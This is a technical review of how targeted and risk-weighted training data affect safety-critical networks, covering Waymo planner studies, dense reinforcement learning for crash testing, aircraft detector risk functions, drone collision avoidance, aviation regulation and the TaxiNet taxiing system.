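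There is less evidence on repeated rounds of retraining. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) searched for AI-generated images that fool a network meant to recognise them. The first round raised the network's accuracy by 14.6%, and the next two added 1.3% and 0.7%. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between retraining a detector and computing new printed patterns that confuse it. The retrained detectors were more robust, but new patterns still lowered their performance.

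In *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, Dobhal and Singh (2026) tested whether targeting itself helps, using networks that trace the outlines of camouflaged animals instead of drawing boxes. They sorted 4,040 real images into 75 clusters, measured how uncertain a network was about each cluster, and added 1,000 generated images to its training set, with more for the uncertain clusters. Other networks received 1,000 generated images chosen at random. Over eight training runs of each kind, targeting raised the score on real test images by 0.0024, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference would have had to exceed 0.0069 to stand out from the variation between runs.

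The network's uncertainty might have been a poor guide to its errors, so Dobhal and Singh also distributed the images according to the true error in each cluster, which engineers would not normally know. The advantage over random selection was 0.0008. Favouring the clusters about which the network was most certain did no measurable harm. A small benefit is still possible, since the plausible range for the main comparison runs from −0.0020 to 0.0067. Images built around specific failures might also work better, because the method targeted whole clusters and the generator only painted new backgrounds around existing animals.

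## Drawing driving scenarios for training by importance sampling

A planner, the network that chooses a car's path, can learn little about avoiding crashes from most logged driving. In a random sample of logs from the self-driving company Waymo, about half of the scenes had no other moving road user, as Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) report in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. Collecting more logs helps slowly, because learning about rarer events often takes dramatically more data, as *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues. Engineers can instead sample more often from the rare scenarios they already have. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) points out that replaying ordinary traffic, training on a curriculum and training against adversarial traffic differ mainly in the distribution of scenarios, not in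 how the network learns from them.

### Oversampling with and without weights

Suppose hard braking on ice makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios on the road, and engineers raise its share of the training draws to 20%. They can then multiply the error on each scenario by an importance weight p/q, as in a failure-rate estimate. The weight is 0.001/0.2 = 0.005 for the icy scenarios and 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25, for the rest. These weights cancel the oversampling:

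E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · ℓ(x)] = E_p[ℓ(x)],

where ℓ(x) is the network's error on scenario x, E_q is the average over the training draws and E_p is the average over the road. The training objective is therefore unchanged. Without the weights, the icy scenarios count 200 times as much as they do on the road. Compared with an ordinary scenario, each one counts about 250 times as much, because the ordinary scenarios also lose a fifth of their share.

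Suppose the network learns only one number, the gap g in seconds to the car in front. Its error is (g − 2)² in ordinary traffic and (g − 6)² on ice. If ice makes up 0.1% of training scenarios, as it does on the road, the best gap is 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 6 = 2.004 seconds. Oversampling ice to 20% of scenarios gives the same answer if the errors are weighted to correct for it. Without the weights, the best gap is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 seconds, which is safer on ice but too cautious in ordinary traffic.

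The weighted version still has the advantage of a less noisy gradient, the slope of the error that training follows to improve the network. At the best gap, the gradient from a single scenario has a standard deviation of 0.253 with draws that match the road and 0.020 with weighted oversampling. Ordinary sampling would need about 160 times as many scenarios per training step to get the same precision. But if the gradients vary mainly among ordinary scenarios, which now get fewer draws and a weight of 1.25, weighting raises the variance by about 25%.

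A network that recognises ice could keep 6 seconds on ice and 2 seconds elsewhere. All three schemes would then have the same best solution and differ only in how quickly training finds it. The weights matter more if the network can't tell the situations apart or if training stops before it has learned both.

Correct weights are necessary for estimating a failure rate, but engineers may have good reasons to leave them out of training. A crash matters more than a slightly clumsy lane change, and the collision-risk weights used for aircraft were deliberately chosen to reflect that kind of judgement. In the icy example, however, the factor of 250 is just a by-product of choosing 20%.

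### Ranking scenarios by predicted difficulty

Waymo tests new planners by having them drive through recorded scenes in simulation. Bronstein and colleagues used the results to train a difficulty predictor, a small network that estimates from a recording whether a planner would cause a collision or near miss. Its training set had 5,600 recordings with such an outcome and 80,000 without.

They used it to score more than 5 million ten-second segments from over 14,000 hours of driving, and sorted these into ten equal buckets by difficulty. They then trained a new planner to imitate the recorded driving. None of their three main schemes used importance weights:

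- "Hardest 10%" used only the top bucket.
- "Fixed mix" drew from each bucket in proportion to the range of scores it covered, so about 57% of draws came from the hardest bucket and 2% from the easiest.
- "Gradual shift" started with equal shares and moved towards about 35% from the hardest bucket and 1% from the easiest.

The test used 20,000 randomly chosen segments and counted a collision, leaving the road or leaving the route as a failure. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with standard errors for the failure rate:

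| Training data | Collisions | All failures | Distance covered, relative to the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46% | 3.33% ± 0.20 | 81.2% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% ± 0.13 | 81.1% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% ± 0.13 | 81.9% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% ± 0.10 | 78.0% |
| Fixed mix, 10% of data | 1.17% | 3.07% ± 0.17 | 80.7% |
| Gradual shift, 10% of data | 1.25% | 2.92% ± 0.11 | 80.5% |

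The planner trained on a random 10% is a good control because it had as much data and as many training steps as the others. The planner trained with the gradual shift had 17% fewer collisions than this control and 11% fewer failures overall. The difference in overall failures is about two standard errors. Training on ten times as much random data made no measurable difference.

On the hardest tenth of the test segments, the hardest-10% and fixed-mix planners had much lower failure rates than the control. On easy segments they were no better than the control, and they left the road or the route more often. The gradual-shift planner improved less on hard segments but performed well on easy ones, so it had the lowest overall failure rate of the three.

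Part of the apparent gain comes from driving shorter distances. The hardest-10% planner had 5% fewer failures per segment than the control but covered less distance, so its failures per distance driven were only about 2% lower. In a separate test with busier scenes and other vehicles that could react, the fixed mix reduced failures from 3.05% to 2.13%, but the distance covered fell from 84.6% to 75.5%.

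### A direct comparison of the two choices

Bronstein and colleagues also tested an adaptive sampler, with and without importance weights. Every 1,000 training steps, it set the probability of drawing from bucket i in proportion to exp(γLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the planner's recent average training loss on that bucket. A larger γ concentrates the draws on buckets with a high loss. They raised each importance weight to a power β, so β = 0 means no weighting and β = 1 means full weighting. The failure rates on ordinary driving, from six to ten training runs each, were:

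| Oversampling | No weights (β = 0) | Partial weights (β = 0.5) | Full weights (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (γ = 0.1) | 2.99% | 3.15% | 3.28% |
| Strong (γ = 1) | 2.88% | 3.36% | 3.93% |

With mild oversampling and full weights, the failure rate was the same as for the planner trained on a random 10%. The theory predicts this if the objective hasn't changed and noise was not the main obstacle.

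Strong oversampling with full weights raised collisions to 1.99%, from 1.50% with random data. The sampler took at least 75% of its draws from the hardest bucket and at most 25% from the other nine, so scenarios in those nine had an average weight of at least 3.6. A few heavily weighted examples probably made the gradient noisier, even though the objective was still correct on average.

In this experiment, then, oversampling helped because it changed the objective. The variant with the lowest failure rate on the 20,000 randomly chosen test segments (2.83%) also changed the objective, because it began with full weights and let training depart slightly from them. But Bronstein and colleagues compared more than 20 versions, and the differences among the best few are small enough to be due to chance.

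### Adding reinforcement learning for hard scenarios

Nothing in the training objective of a planner that only imitates penalises a crash directly. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added reinforcement learning with a simple safety reward. The combined method looks for a driving policy π that maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E[log π(a | s)],

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s, γ (here a discount factor) makes later rewards count less, and λ sets the importance of imitation. The second average runs over the recorded driving, so it rewards the policy for giving a high probability to what the recorded driver did. R is negative when the car comes within 1 m of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and zero otherwise.

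Lu and colleagues used Waymo data from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They trained planners on all 6.4 million segments, on 400,000 from the hardest 10%, or on 40,000 from the hardest 1%, as ranked by the difficulty predictor. They did not use importance weights, which could not have restored the original objective because they cannot correct for scenarios that the sampler never draws.

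The main comparison was with a planner that learns by imitation in a simulator, where a second network tries to tell its driving from the recorded driving. Here a failure is a collision or leaving the road, and each figure is the average of three training runs:

| Method | Training data | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all driving | Distance covered, all driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
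| Imitation | All | 7.28% | 4.22% | 2.48% | 99.6% |
| Imitation | Hardest 10% | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Imitation | Hardest 1% | 4.24% | 3.16% | 3.79% | 93.1% |
| Combined | All | 3.72% | 2.88% | 3.35% | 95.3% |
| Combined | Hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 87.6% |
| Combined | Hardest 1% | 3.61% | 2.96% | 3.38% | 75.0% |

Training by imitation on only the hardest 10% of the data, rather than all of it, cut failures on the hardest scenarios by 42% with one-sixteenth as many segments. Failures across all driving stayed about the same. Adding reinforcement learning cut failures on the hardest scenarios by another 38%, the study's main result.

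When both trained on the hardest 10%, the combined method failed slightly more often than imitation on all driving, at 2.81% against 2.45%. With three runs each, that difference may be due to chance, but the results show no benefit on ordinary driving. The combined planner also covered less distance, though Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made it drive further without a large loss of safety.

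The combined planner failed on 3.61% of the hardest scenarios when trained on only the hardest 1%, compared with 2.59% when trained on the hardest 10%. It apparently needed some less extreme examples to learn to handle the hardest ones.

Some of the recorded failures may be artefacts of the simulator, where the other vehicles repeat their logged movements. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each planner by hand. In 15 of the combined planner's failures, but only 6 of the imitation planner's, a replayed vehicle hit the planner's vehicle after it had left the recorded path. A real driver might have braked in some of these cases.

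### Dense deep reinforcement learning

Dense deep reinforcement learning selects moments within a run instead of whole scenarios. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used it to train a network that controls the traffic around a self-driving car. This network was used to test the car, not to drive it.

They call a state uncritical if none of the available actions changes the expected outcome. For example, nothing the surrounding cars do in the next tenth of a second will affect the chance of a crash if they are all far away. Many reinforcement learning methods build their gradient from terms of the form

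Q(s, a) · ∇log π(a | s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in state s. In an uncritical state, Q has the same value v for every action, so the average of these terms over the actions is

v · Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = v · ∇Σₐ π(a | s) = v · ∇1 = 0.

Individual samples from uncritical states are still positive or negative, so these states add noise but no information. Feng and colleagues prove that dropping them leaves the gradient correct on average. They also show that, under a further assumption they consider valid early in training, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of states removed.

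In one experiment, the network controlled the eight cars nearest to a self-driving car on a simulated three-lane highway and earned a reward for making it crash. The dense method discarded 99.3% of the time steps, including every step of 80.5% of the runs. The network learned to raise the car's crash rate from the remaining steps, but made no progress when the same learning algorithm used all the data.

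This differs from training only on Waymo's hardest segments. An easy segment may contain no danger, but the planner's steering still determines whether the car stays on the road. Discarding such segments therefore changes the objective, which is consistent with the extra failures Bronstein and colleagues found on easy scenarios. The dense method has a similar weakness if it mislabels a critical state as uncritical. Feng and colleagues identify critical states with an approximate model of the car's crash risk over a short period, such as the next second.

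The main task, estimating a car's crash rate, did use importance weights. The trained traffic caused about 20,000 times as many crashes per run as ordinary traffic, and weighting each crash corrected the estimate to match the rate in ordinary traffic.

Feng and colleagues left training the driver to future work, so their study gives no failure rate for a retrained car. In *A safe lane-changing strategy for autonomous vehicles*, Ran, Liang and Liu (2025) propose using dense reinforcement learning for the car's own lane changes. They combine it with prioritised experience replay, which reuses the most informative past experiences more often.

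### How a difficulty predictor goes stale

A difficulty predictor learns from the failures of particular planners, so it can become outdated when retraining changes where the planner fails. Suppose cut-ins and merges are equally common, and the old planner fails on 10% of cut-ins and 1% of merges. A sampler that draws scenarios in proportion to these rates will draw cut-ins 91% of the time. After retraining, the planner fails on 1% of cut-ins and 3% of merges. Cut-ins should now make up 25% of the draws, but a sampler that still uses the old predictor keeps them at 91%, so further training mostly repeats what the planner has already learned.

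Bronstein and colleagues reduced this problem by training the predictor on failures of several planners in different areas, so that it would depend less on the quirks of any one planner. The predictor transferred well to a new planner, whose collision rate rose with the predicted difficulty even though the predictor's data was more than six months older than the planner's training data. The adaptive sampler, which did not use the scores to set its probabilities, also drew most often from the buckets with the highest predicted difficulty.

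The ranking seems to have become less accurate after training on hard scenarios. For the planner trained on the hardest 10%, the rate of leaving the road no longer rose consistently with predicted difficulty. The mismatch was larger for Lu and colleagues' combined planner trained on the hardest 10%, which failed on 1.76% of the harder half of driving but on 2.81% of all driving. If the two test sets are comparable, it failed on about 3.9% of the easier half. This estimate is rough because the test sets came from different recordings, and collisions with replayed traffic may account for some of the failures. Still, a sampler that kept using the old ranking would draw fewer scenarios from the easier half, even though this planner seems to have failed more often there.

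One remedy is to run the new planner on a fresh sample of scenarios and retrain the predictor on the results, but this requires some of the simulation that the predictor was meant to avoid. The adaptive sampler avoids these extra simulations by using the loss already computed during training, but a high imitation loss does not always mean a high risk of crashing.

Newer methods try to match the scenarios to the current policy. *CurricuVLM* (2025) adjusts the difficulty of the scenarios it generates as the driving policy improves. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) criticises samplers that lag behind the policy and so choose scenarios whose difficulty no longer matches what it can handle. It also warns that a scenario may be hard because no driver could avoid the crash. Training on such cases gives the policy little useful feedback and can make it drive too cautiously. Bronstein and colleagues'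 predictor partly guards against this, because its training labels counted only collisions and near misses that were the planner's fault.

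## Weighting perception errors by collision risk in aircraft

Some collisions would happen whatever a perception network reported, so training it on the scenes just before them is of little use. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) calculate how much a given perception error in a given situation adds to the risk of collision. They use the result to train a network that detects other aircraft in camera images.

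Corso and colleagues study a system in which a detector examines each image from a camera on an aircraft. If the detector finds another aircraft, called the intruder, the first aircraft interrogates the intruder electronically to learn its relative altitude and other details. A controller loosely modelled on ACAS X then commands a climb or descent at 8 m/s, or does nothing. They change only the detector.

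### The risk function

The state s consists of whether an intruder is present, its relative altitude h, the rate at which h changes, the controller's previous command, and the time τ until the planes are too close horizontally. The error ε is 1 if the detector misses an intruder and 0 if it finds one. False alarms make flights less efficient, but Corso and colleagues assume they don't affect collision risk, so the risk function excludes them.

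The method treats perception errors as the actions in a Markov decision process, much as adaptive stress testing treats disturbances. The errors occur at random rather than being chosen by a search, with probabilities π(ε | s) modeled on an existing detector. To estimate these probabilities, Corso and colleagues ran 10,000 images through a baseline detector and fitted a small network that predicts the chance of detection from τ and the size of h.

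Let Z(s, ε) be the future cost after error ε in state s. The risk function is

ρ_α(s, ε) = CVaR_α[Z(s, ε)],

where CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. With α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and with α = 0.9 it is the average of the worst tenth. A higher α adds caution, which is useful because the new detector will not make exactly the same errors as the old one.

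The only cost comes when τ reaches zero. It is 150 − |h|, with h in metres, so passing at the same altitude costs 150 and passing 150 m apart costs nothing. Dynamic programming starts from these known costs and works backwards one second at a time. For α = 0, each step computes

ρ₀(s, ε) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, g(ŝ)) · Σ_ε′ π(ε′ | s′) · ρ₀(s′, ε′),

where ŝ is the state as perceived, g(ŝ) is the controller's command, and T is the probability that this command leads to state s′. For other values of α, the program needs the whole distribution of costs, so it stores the probabilities of 50 cost levels for each state and error. The calculation took less than ten seconds on one processor.

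### An early miss and a late miss

Suppose two planes are at the same altitude on a collision course. For simplicity, let a near mid-air collision count as 1 and any other outcome as 0, so that ρ₀ is the probability of a near mid-air collision. The camera takes one image per second, the detector finds the intruder in 30% of images, and a single detection starts a climb at 8 m/s. The plane needs 6.25 seconds to gain the required 50 m of vertical separation, so the last useful image comes 7 seconds before the collision would occur.

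If the detector misses the intruder with 20 seconds left, it has 13 more useful chances. The probability that it misses all of them is 0.7¹³, or about 1%. With 8 seconds left, it has only one more chance, so that probability is 70%.

| Time left | Useful images still to come | Risk if detected | Risk if missed | Added risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 13 | 0% | 1% | 1 |
| 12 s | 5 | 0% | 17% | 17 |
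| 8 s | 1 | 0% | 70% | 70 |
| 7 s | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| 5 s | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The planes are in the most danger with 5 seconds left, but by then a detection makes no difference.

Too much caution can hide these distinctions. With α = 0.9, the risk of a miss at 12 seconds rises to 100%, the same as at 7 seconds, because more than a tenth of the outcomes are near mid-air collisions.

The example assumes that each miss is independent of the last, and Corso and colleagues' error model likewise depends only on the current state. A grey plane against a grey cloud is probably as hard to see one second later, so an early miss may be much more dangerous than the 1% suggests. Corso and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that their method doesn't suit perception systems that combine information over time.

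### Using the risk function in training

One use is to add the risk to the training loss:

L_R(s, ŝ) = L(s, ŝ) + λρ_α(s, ŝ − s),

where L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the importance of risk. The detector outputs a confidence p̂ between 0 and 1 and reports an aircraft if p̂ exceeds a threshold. A threshold gives training no useful slope to follow, so Corso and colleagues interpolate:

ρ(s, p̂) = p̂ · ρ(s, 0) + (1 − p̂) · ρ(s, 1).

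In the example, raising the confidence by 0.1 lowers this term by 0.07 with 8 seconds left, by 0.001 with 20 seconds left, and not at all with 5 seconds left.

The other use is to decide which images to generate. Each state gets the weight

w(s) = max over ε of ρ_α(s, ε) − ρ_α(s, 0),

which is the last column of the table. The generator draws a state at random and keeps it with a probability proportional to its weight. If the states from 1 to 20 seconds were equally common at first, those from 7 to 10 seconds would go from 20% of the images to about 77%, and those below 7 seconds would disappear. As with oversampling without importance weights, this changes the training objective, but the size of the change now follows from an estimate of risk.

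Neither use requires searching for counterexamples. However, the weights depend on the old detector's error rates, so they can become outdated just as a difficulty predictor can. If retraining raised the detection rate in the example from 30% to 50%, the risk of a miss at 12 seconds would fall from 17% to 3%.

Corso and colleagues first tested both uses on a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep within 45° of upright. A network estimated the pendulum's motion from images. With the loss term, the average time to failure rose from 234 to 492 steps, out of a maximum of 500. In a separate test with only 50 training examples, risk-driven data raised it from 152 to 500. Both results are for the best of five settings of α. The others also beat the baselines, averaging 391 to 489 steps with the loss term and 273 to 438 with the data.

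### Near mid-air collisions before and after

For the aircraft experiment, Corso and colleagues generated images in the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and trained YOLOv5s, a detector with 7.2 million weights. They trained three networks with each method, each on 10,000 images, so the risk-driven networks had no more training data than the others.

The test consisted of 1,000 simulated encounters near Palo Alto airport. The planes approached nearly head-on at 45 to 55 m/s each, and every encounter would end in a near mid-air collision if the controller did nothing. The experiment defined this as passing within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally. The usual limits are 100 feet (30 m) and 500 feet (152 m), according to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review of the field. Precision and recall come from a separate set of 1,000 images with the intruder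 placed uniformly in view:

| Training method | Near mid-air collisions, compared with baseline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.03 |
| Risk in the loss | Slightly fewer | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Risk-driven images | 33% fewer | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.01 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.01 |

The number of near mid-air collisions fell by a third even though recall barely changed. This can happen if the detector finds more intruders while there is still time to avoid them and fewer afterward. Suppose one detector finds 30% of intruders in each of the last four images that are early enough to avoid a collision, and in each of the four images after that. It fails to warn in time in 0.7⁴, or 24%, of encounters. Another detector that finds 40% in each of the first four images and 20% in each of the later four has the same recall,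 but fails to warn in time in only 13% of encounters.

The steady precision suggests that the networks didn't improve simply by reporting aircraft more often. But the precision test used images with an intruder in view, so it provides little evidence about false alarms in an empty sky.

Some of the 33% may come from training on views more like those in the test, rather than from the risk weights. Corso and colleagues sampled the intruder's orientation uniformly for the baseline. For the risk-driven images, they used relative headings of 120° to 240° and speeds of 45 to 55 m/s, the same ranges as in the test encounters. A control network trained on nearly head-on encounters without risk weights would separate the two effects. With only three networks per method, the gap between 33% and 37% could also be due to chance.

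Corso and colleagues don't report recall at each distance, so recall could have fallen at distances where a detection matters less, even though the average held steady. A later paper by some of the same researchers plots detection against distance for a baseline and a risk-driven network, but doesn't discuss whether the risk-driven network was worse at any distance.

### Deriving detector requirements from collision risk

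That later paper, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, starts from an acceptable collision risk and works out how good the detector has to be. It describes a detector by its horizontal field of view and by a line for the probability of detection at distance r:

P(r) = y₀(1 − r/x₀) for r between 200 and 1,000 m, and zero otherwise.

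With y₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2,000 m, for example, the detector must find 75% of intruders at 500 m and 50% of those just inside 1,000 m. Katz and colleagues drew each line so that it never exceeded the real network's detection rate. In 200 simulated encounters, these simplified detectors led to more near mid-air collisions than the real networks, as expected of a cautious model.

They called a combination of x₀, y₀ and field of view safe if fewer than 30% of encounters ended in a near mid-air collision. Without avoidance, every encounter would have ended in one, so this is a risk ratio (the risk with a system divided by the risk without it) of 0.3. That limit is lenient. The 2025 review cites an estimate that TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of eight when one aircraft carries it, a ratio of about 0.125, though for different encounters.

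Testing all 3,528 combinations with 10,000 encounters each took about 35 million simulations. Most combinations need far fewer than 10,000. If nothing is known about the failure rate beforehand, eight runs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that it is below 30%, but a combination that fails 25% of the time needs about 200 runs. Katz and colleagues' method, smoothing bandits, therefore uses the results so far to choose which combination to simulate next. It also uses results from neighbouring combinations, but gives them less weight where the failure rate changes quickly. It identified the safe combinations more efficiently than two established methods, and more than 95% of those it classified as safe were safe.

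Engineers could then check a retrained detector against the line using images alone. But if the line is based only on distance, they could overlook failures that cluster in certain conditions. For example, a detector that finds every plane in a clear sky and none against cloud could have an acceptable average detection rate and still miss the other plane throughout a cloudy encounter.

### Errors in the intruder's position

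Both studies of the detector assume that once the aircraft has seen an intruder, it knows the intruder's position. In the experiment by Corso and colleagues, the aircraft gets this position from an electronic query, but the 2025 review notes that gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder to answer one. A camera is most useful for detecting these aircraft.

In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for Amazon's MK30 drone. The drone can reliably detect such aircraft only within 1 km, which leaves seconds to react. Cameras measure direction well but distance poorly, so the errors in an intruder's predicted position lie mostly in the plane that contains both aircraft's flight directions. The team compared steering directly away from the predicted position with steering perpendicular to that plane.

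In 10,000 simulated encounters, 980 ended in a collision if the drone did nothing. Steering away from the predicted position failed to prevent 33 of those collisions and caused 48 new ones, for a risk ratio of 8.27%. Steering away from the plane failed to prevent 25 and caused 9 new ones, for a ratio of 3.47%. Callari and colleagues more than halved the number of collisions without retraining the detector, by accounting for its errors when choosing a manoeuvre.

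When they halved the vertical room for manoeuvre to 15 m, the order reversed, with ratios of 8.8% for steering away from the predicted position and 12.7% for steering away from the plane. The harm from a perception error therefore depends on how the aircraft responds, and engineers would have to recompute a risk function after changing the controller.

### Learned components and regulators

Regulators have accepted ACAS X, which chooses its advice from a table of costs computed by dynamic programming. Its developers tuned it over 15 months, alternating between simulated tests and changes to the logic, according to a 2025 review by Katz and colleagues. Standards bodies then published the logic as computer code, and each installation still needs approval from an aviation authority. Katz and colleagues say that systems with neural networks will need new certification processes.

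Researchers have proposed replacing such tables with compact neural networks. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports that a planned system needs too much memory for current aircraft computers, and that a neural version will need a stringent safety argument. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines a vertical version that uses nine networks, one for each possible previous instruction to the pilot.

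Standards for learned components were still unfinished in late 2026. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish guidelines for machine learning in aircraft in June 2026, but EUROCAE later listed them as a draft due on 31 December. The US Federal Aviation Administration had until 7 December to issue its final rule on routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, which had been under review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The proposed version includes requirements for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026).

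The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026 the agency published draft guidance that extends to its category of advanced automation, in which a person may not be present during the operation. A detector that triggers a manoeuvre on an aircraft without a pilot would probably belong in that category.

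EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask how developers selected their data and whether it is representative. A risk-weighted training set is deliberately unrepresentative, so a manufacturer would have to justify the weights and test the detector on data that reflects actual operation.

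## TaxiNet: falsifying, diagnosing and retraining an aircraft taxiing system

Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system, and most of their improvement came from images that covered the runway, the weather and the daylight hours evenly. When they added images of the cases the system still got wrong, it performed no better in one experiment and clearly worse in another.

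Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Boeing engineers gave a team at the University of California, Berkeley, a trained network but did not describe the training images, so the team could not know in advance where the gaps might be. After drawing conclusions from a first round of experiments, the Berkeley team learned the training settings, trained its own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. All the published figures come from this copy. The results were qualitatively the same, so they probably don't depend on small differences between the two teams' set-ups.

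### The network, the controller and the test

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of TaxiNet's network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has 24 layers. Five are convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. On 11,108 images from Boeing, the network's average error was 1.19 m in distance and 7.9° in heading. These errors are large for a system that is allowed to stray only 1.5 m, although errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out as the plane moves.

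A smaller version of the system, TinyTaxiNet, shows how simple a handwritten controller can be. It uses the rule

steering angle = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂,

where p̂ is the estimated distance from the centreline and θ̂ is the estimated angle to it. This rule appears in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which still uses the taxiing task as a test case. The minus signs turn the plane back towards the centreline. The rule has no check on whether the estimates are plausible, so if the network places a plane 5 m to the right when it is actually on the centreline, the plane turns left and leaves the line.

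The flight simulator X-Plane rendered the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion. For each run, VerifAI set the six scenario parameters and TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds. The plane started up to 8 m to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 m along the runway, and up to 30° off the runway's direction. Within these ranges, a plane that tracked properly would stay on the runway and could always reach the centreline within ten seconds, so every failure was avoidable.

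About 81% of the starting positions are more than 1.5 m from the centreline and would break Boeing's 1.5 m rule immediately. The main experiments therefore used the ten-second rule, which gives the plane time to return.

### Over 4,000 random runs

Fremont and colleagues sampled more than 4,000 scenarios at random. TaxiNet met the ten-second rule in 55.2% of the runs. In 9.1% of the runs, or about a fifth of the failures, the plane left the runway entirely. Because almost half the runs failed, the team did not need a guided search at this stage.

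These figures measure how well TaxiNet recovers across a wide range of starting positions, weather and daylight. They do not estimate how often it would fail in use, because a plane in the test is no less likely to start 8 m from the centreline and pointing 30° away than to start on the centreline.

### Tracing the failures to their causes

VerifAI recorded the parameters and robustness value of each run in a table. Because there were only six parameters, the researchers could plot robustness against each one and look for patterns without automatic clustering. They found that:

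- TaxiNet passed almost every run in the late morning but failed consistently in the early morning.
- At 8 am it did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, while at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky.
- Performance was similar all along the runway, except when the plane started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m. There it veered off completely, and the median robustness value fell as low as −32.

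A value of −32 means that the plane's greatest distance from the centreline after the first ten seconds was 33.5 m. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images the crossing obscures both the centreline and the edge markings. At 5 m/s, the taxiing speed in related studies, a 30-second run covers 150 m, which would explain why the failures begin about 100 m before the crossing.

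Fremont and colleagues attributed the early-morning failures to dim light but did not test this separately. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) supports this explanation with a different method and a set of images from Boeing. It divides the images into bright and dark, counts how often TaxiNet confuses one position with another in each group, and calculates the probability that the plane strays too far within 40 time steps. If the plane starts straight on the centreline at least 90% of the time, the worst-case probability is 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark.

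The confusion counts differ sharply between bright and dark images. When the plane was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network gave the right answer for 964 bright images and reported a turn to one particular side for 44. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621. Analysing all the images together gives a failure probability of 30.7%, which is far too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones.

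Julian and colleagues tried to make their own taxiing network less sensitive to lighting by shifting the pixel values so that every image had the same average brightness. The network did well in ordinary tests, but those tests covered only 9 am to 3 pm and left out the early hours when TaxiNet consistently failed.

TaxiNet also performed poorly between 2 and 3 pm on clear days, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. Brightness was not the problem, since TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time. When Fremont and colleagues compared images from different hours, they noticed that the plane's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, which fits the better results on cloudy afternoons.

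To test whether shadows caused the afternoon fluctuations, the researchers fixed the plane's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with shadows and once without. The fluctuations disappeared without shadows. This is stronger evidence than the plots because the two sets of runs differed only in whether X-Plane drew shadows. The researchers did not run a similar experiment for the crossing, for example by repainting its markings.

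Some runs also failed at good times of day and on good stretches of runway. Starting at a steep angle or far from the centreline contributed to these failures.

### Where the fault lay

Rerunning the counterexamples with the plane's true position showed that all of the failures came from the network's estimates. Perfect estimates would have prevented them, but the rerun does not show how accurate the estimates need to be, or that retraining is the only remedy. A controller that ignored sudden jumps in the estimates might have avoided some of the failures, just as Amazon's drone avoided more collisions when only its manoeuvre was changed.

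### Retraining from scratch

The researchers sampled fresh scenarios for the new training sets. They kept the training settings and the number of images the same as for the original network, so only the choice of images changed.

One network trained on random draws from the same Scenic program as the failure search, and another trained on scenarios spread more evenly with a Halton sequence. A third trained on the set that overrepresented the intersection and the first 400 m of the runway. Its validation images, used to monitor training, came from the evenly distributed data.

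| Training images | Met the ten-second rule | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% ± 0.8 | 9.1% ± 0.5 |
| Generic, random | 82% ± 0.6 | 3.9% ± 0.3 |
| Generic, Halton | 83% ± 0.6 | 0.6% ± 0.1 |
| Emphasis on intersection and runway start | 86% ± 0.5 | 0.5% ± 0.1 |

The standard errors here assume 4,000 runs per network, roughly the number reported for the original and random versions. Random generic data raised the pass rate by about 27 points, or 27 standard errors of the difference, so chance in the test runs can't explain the gain.

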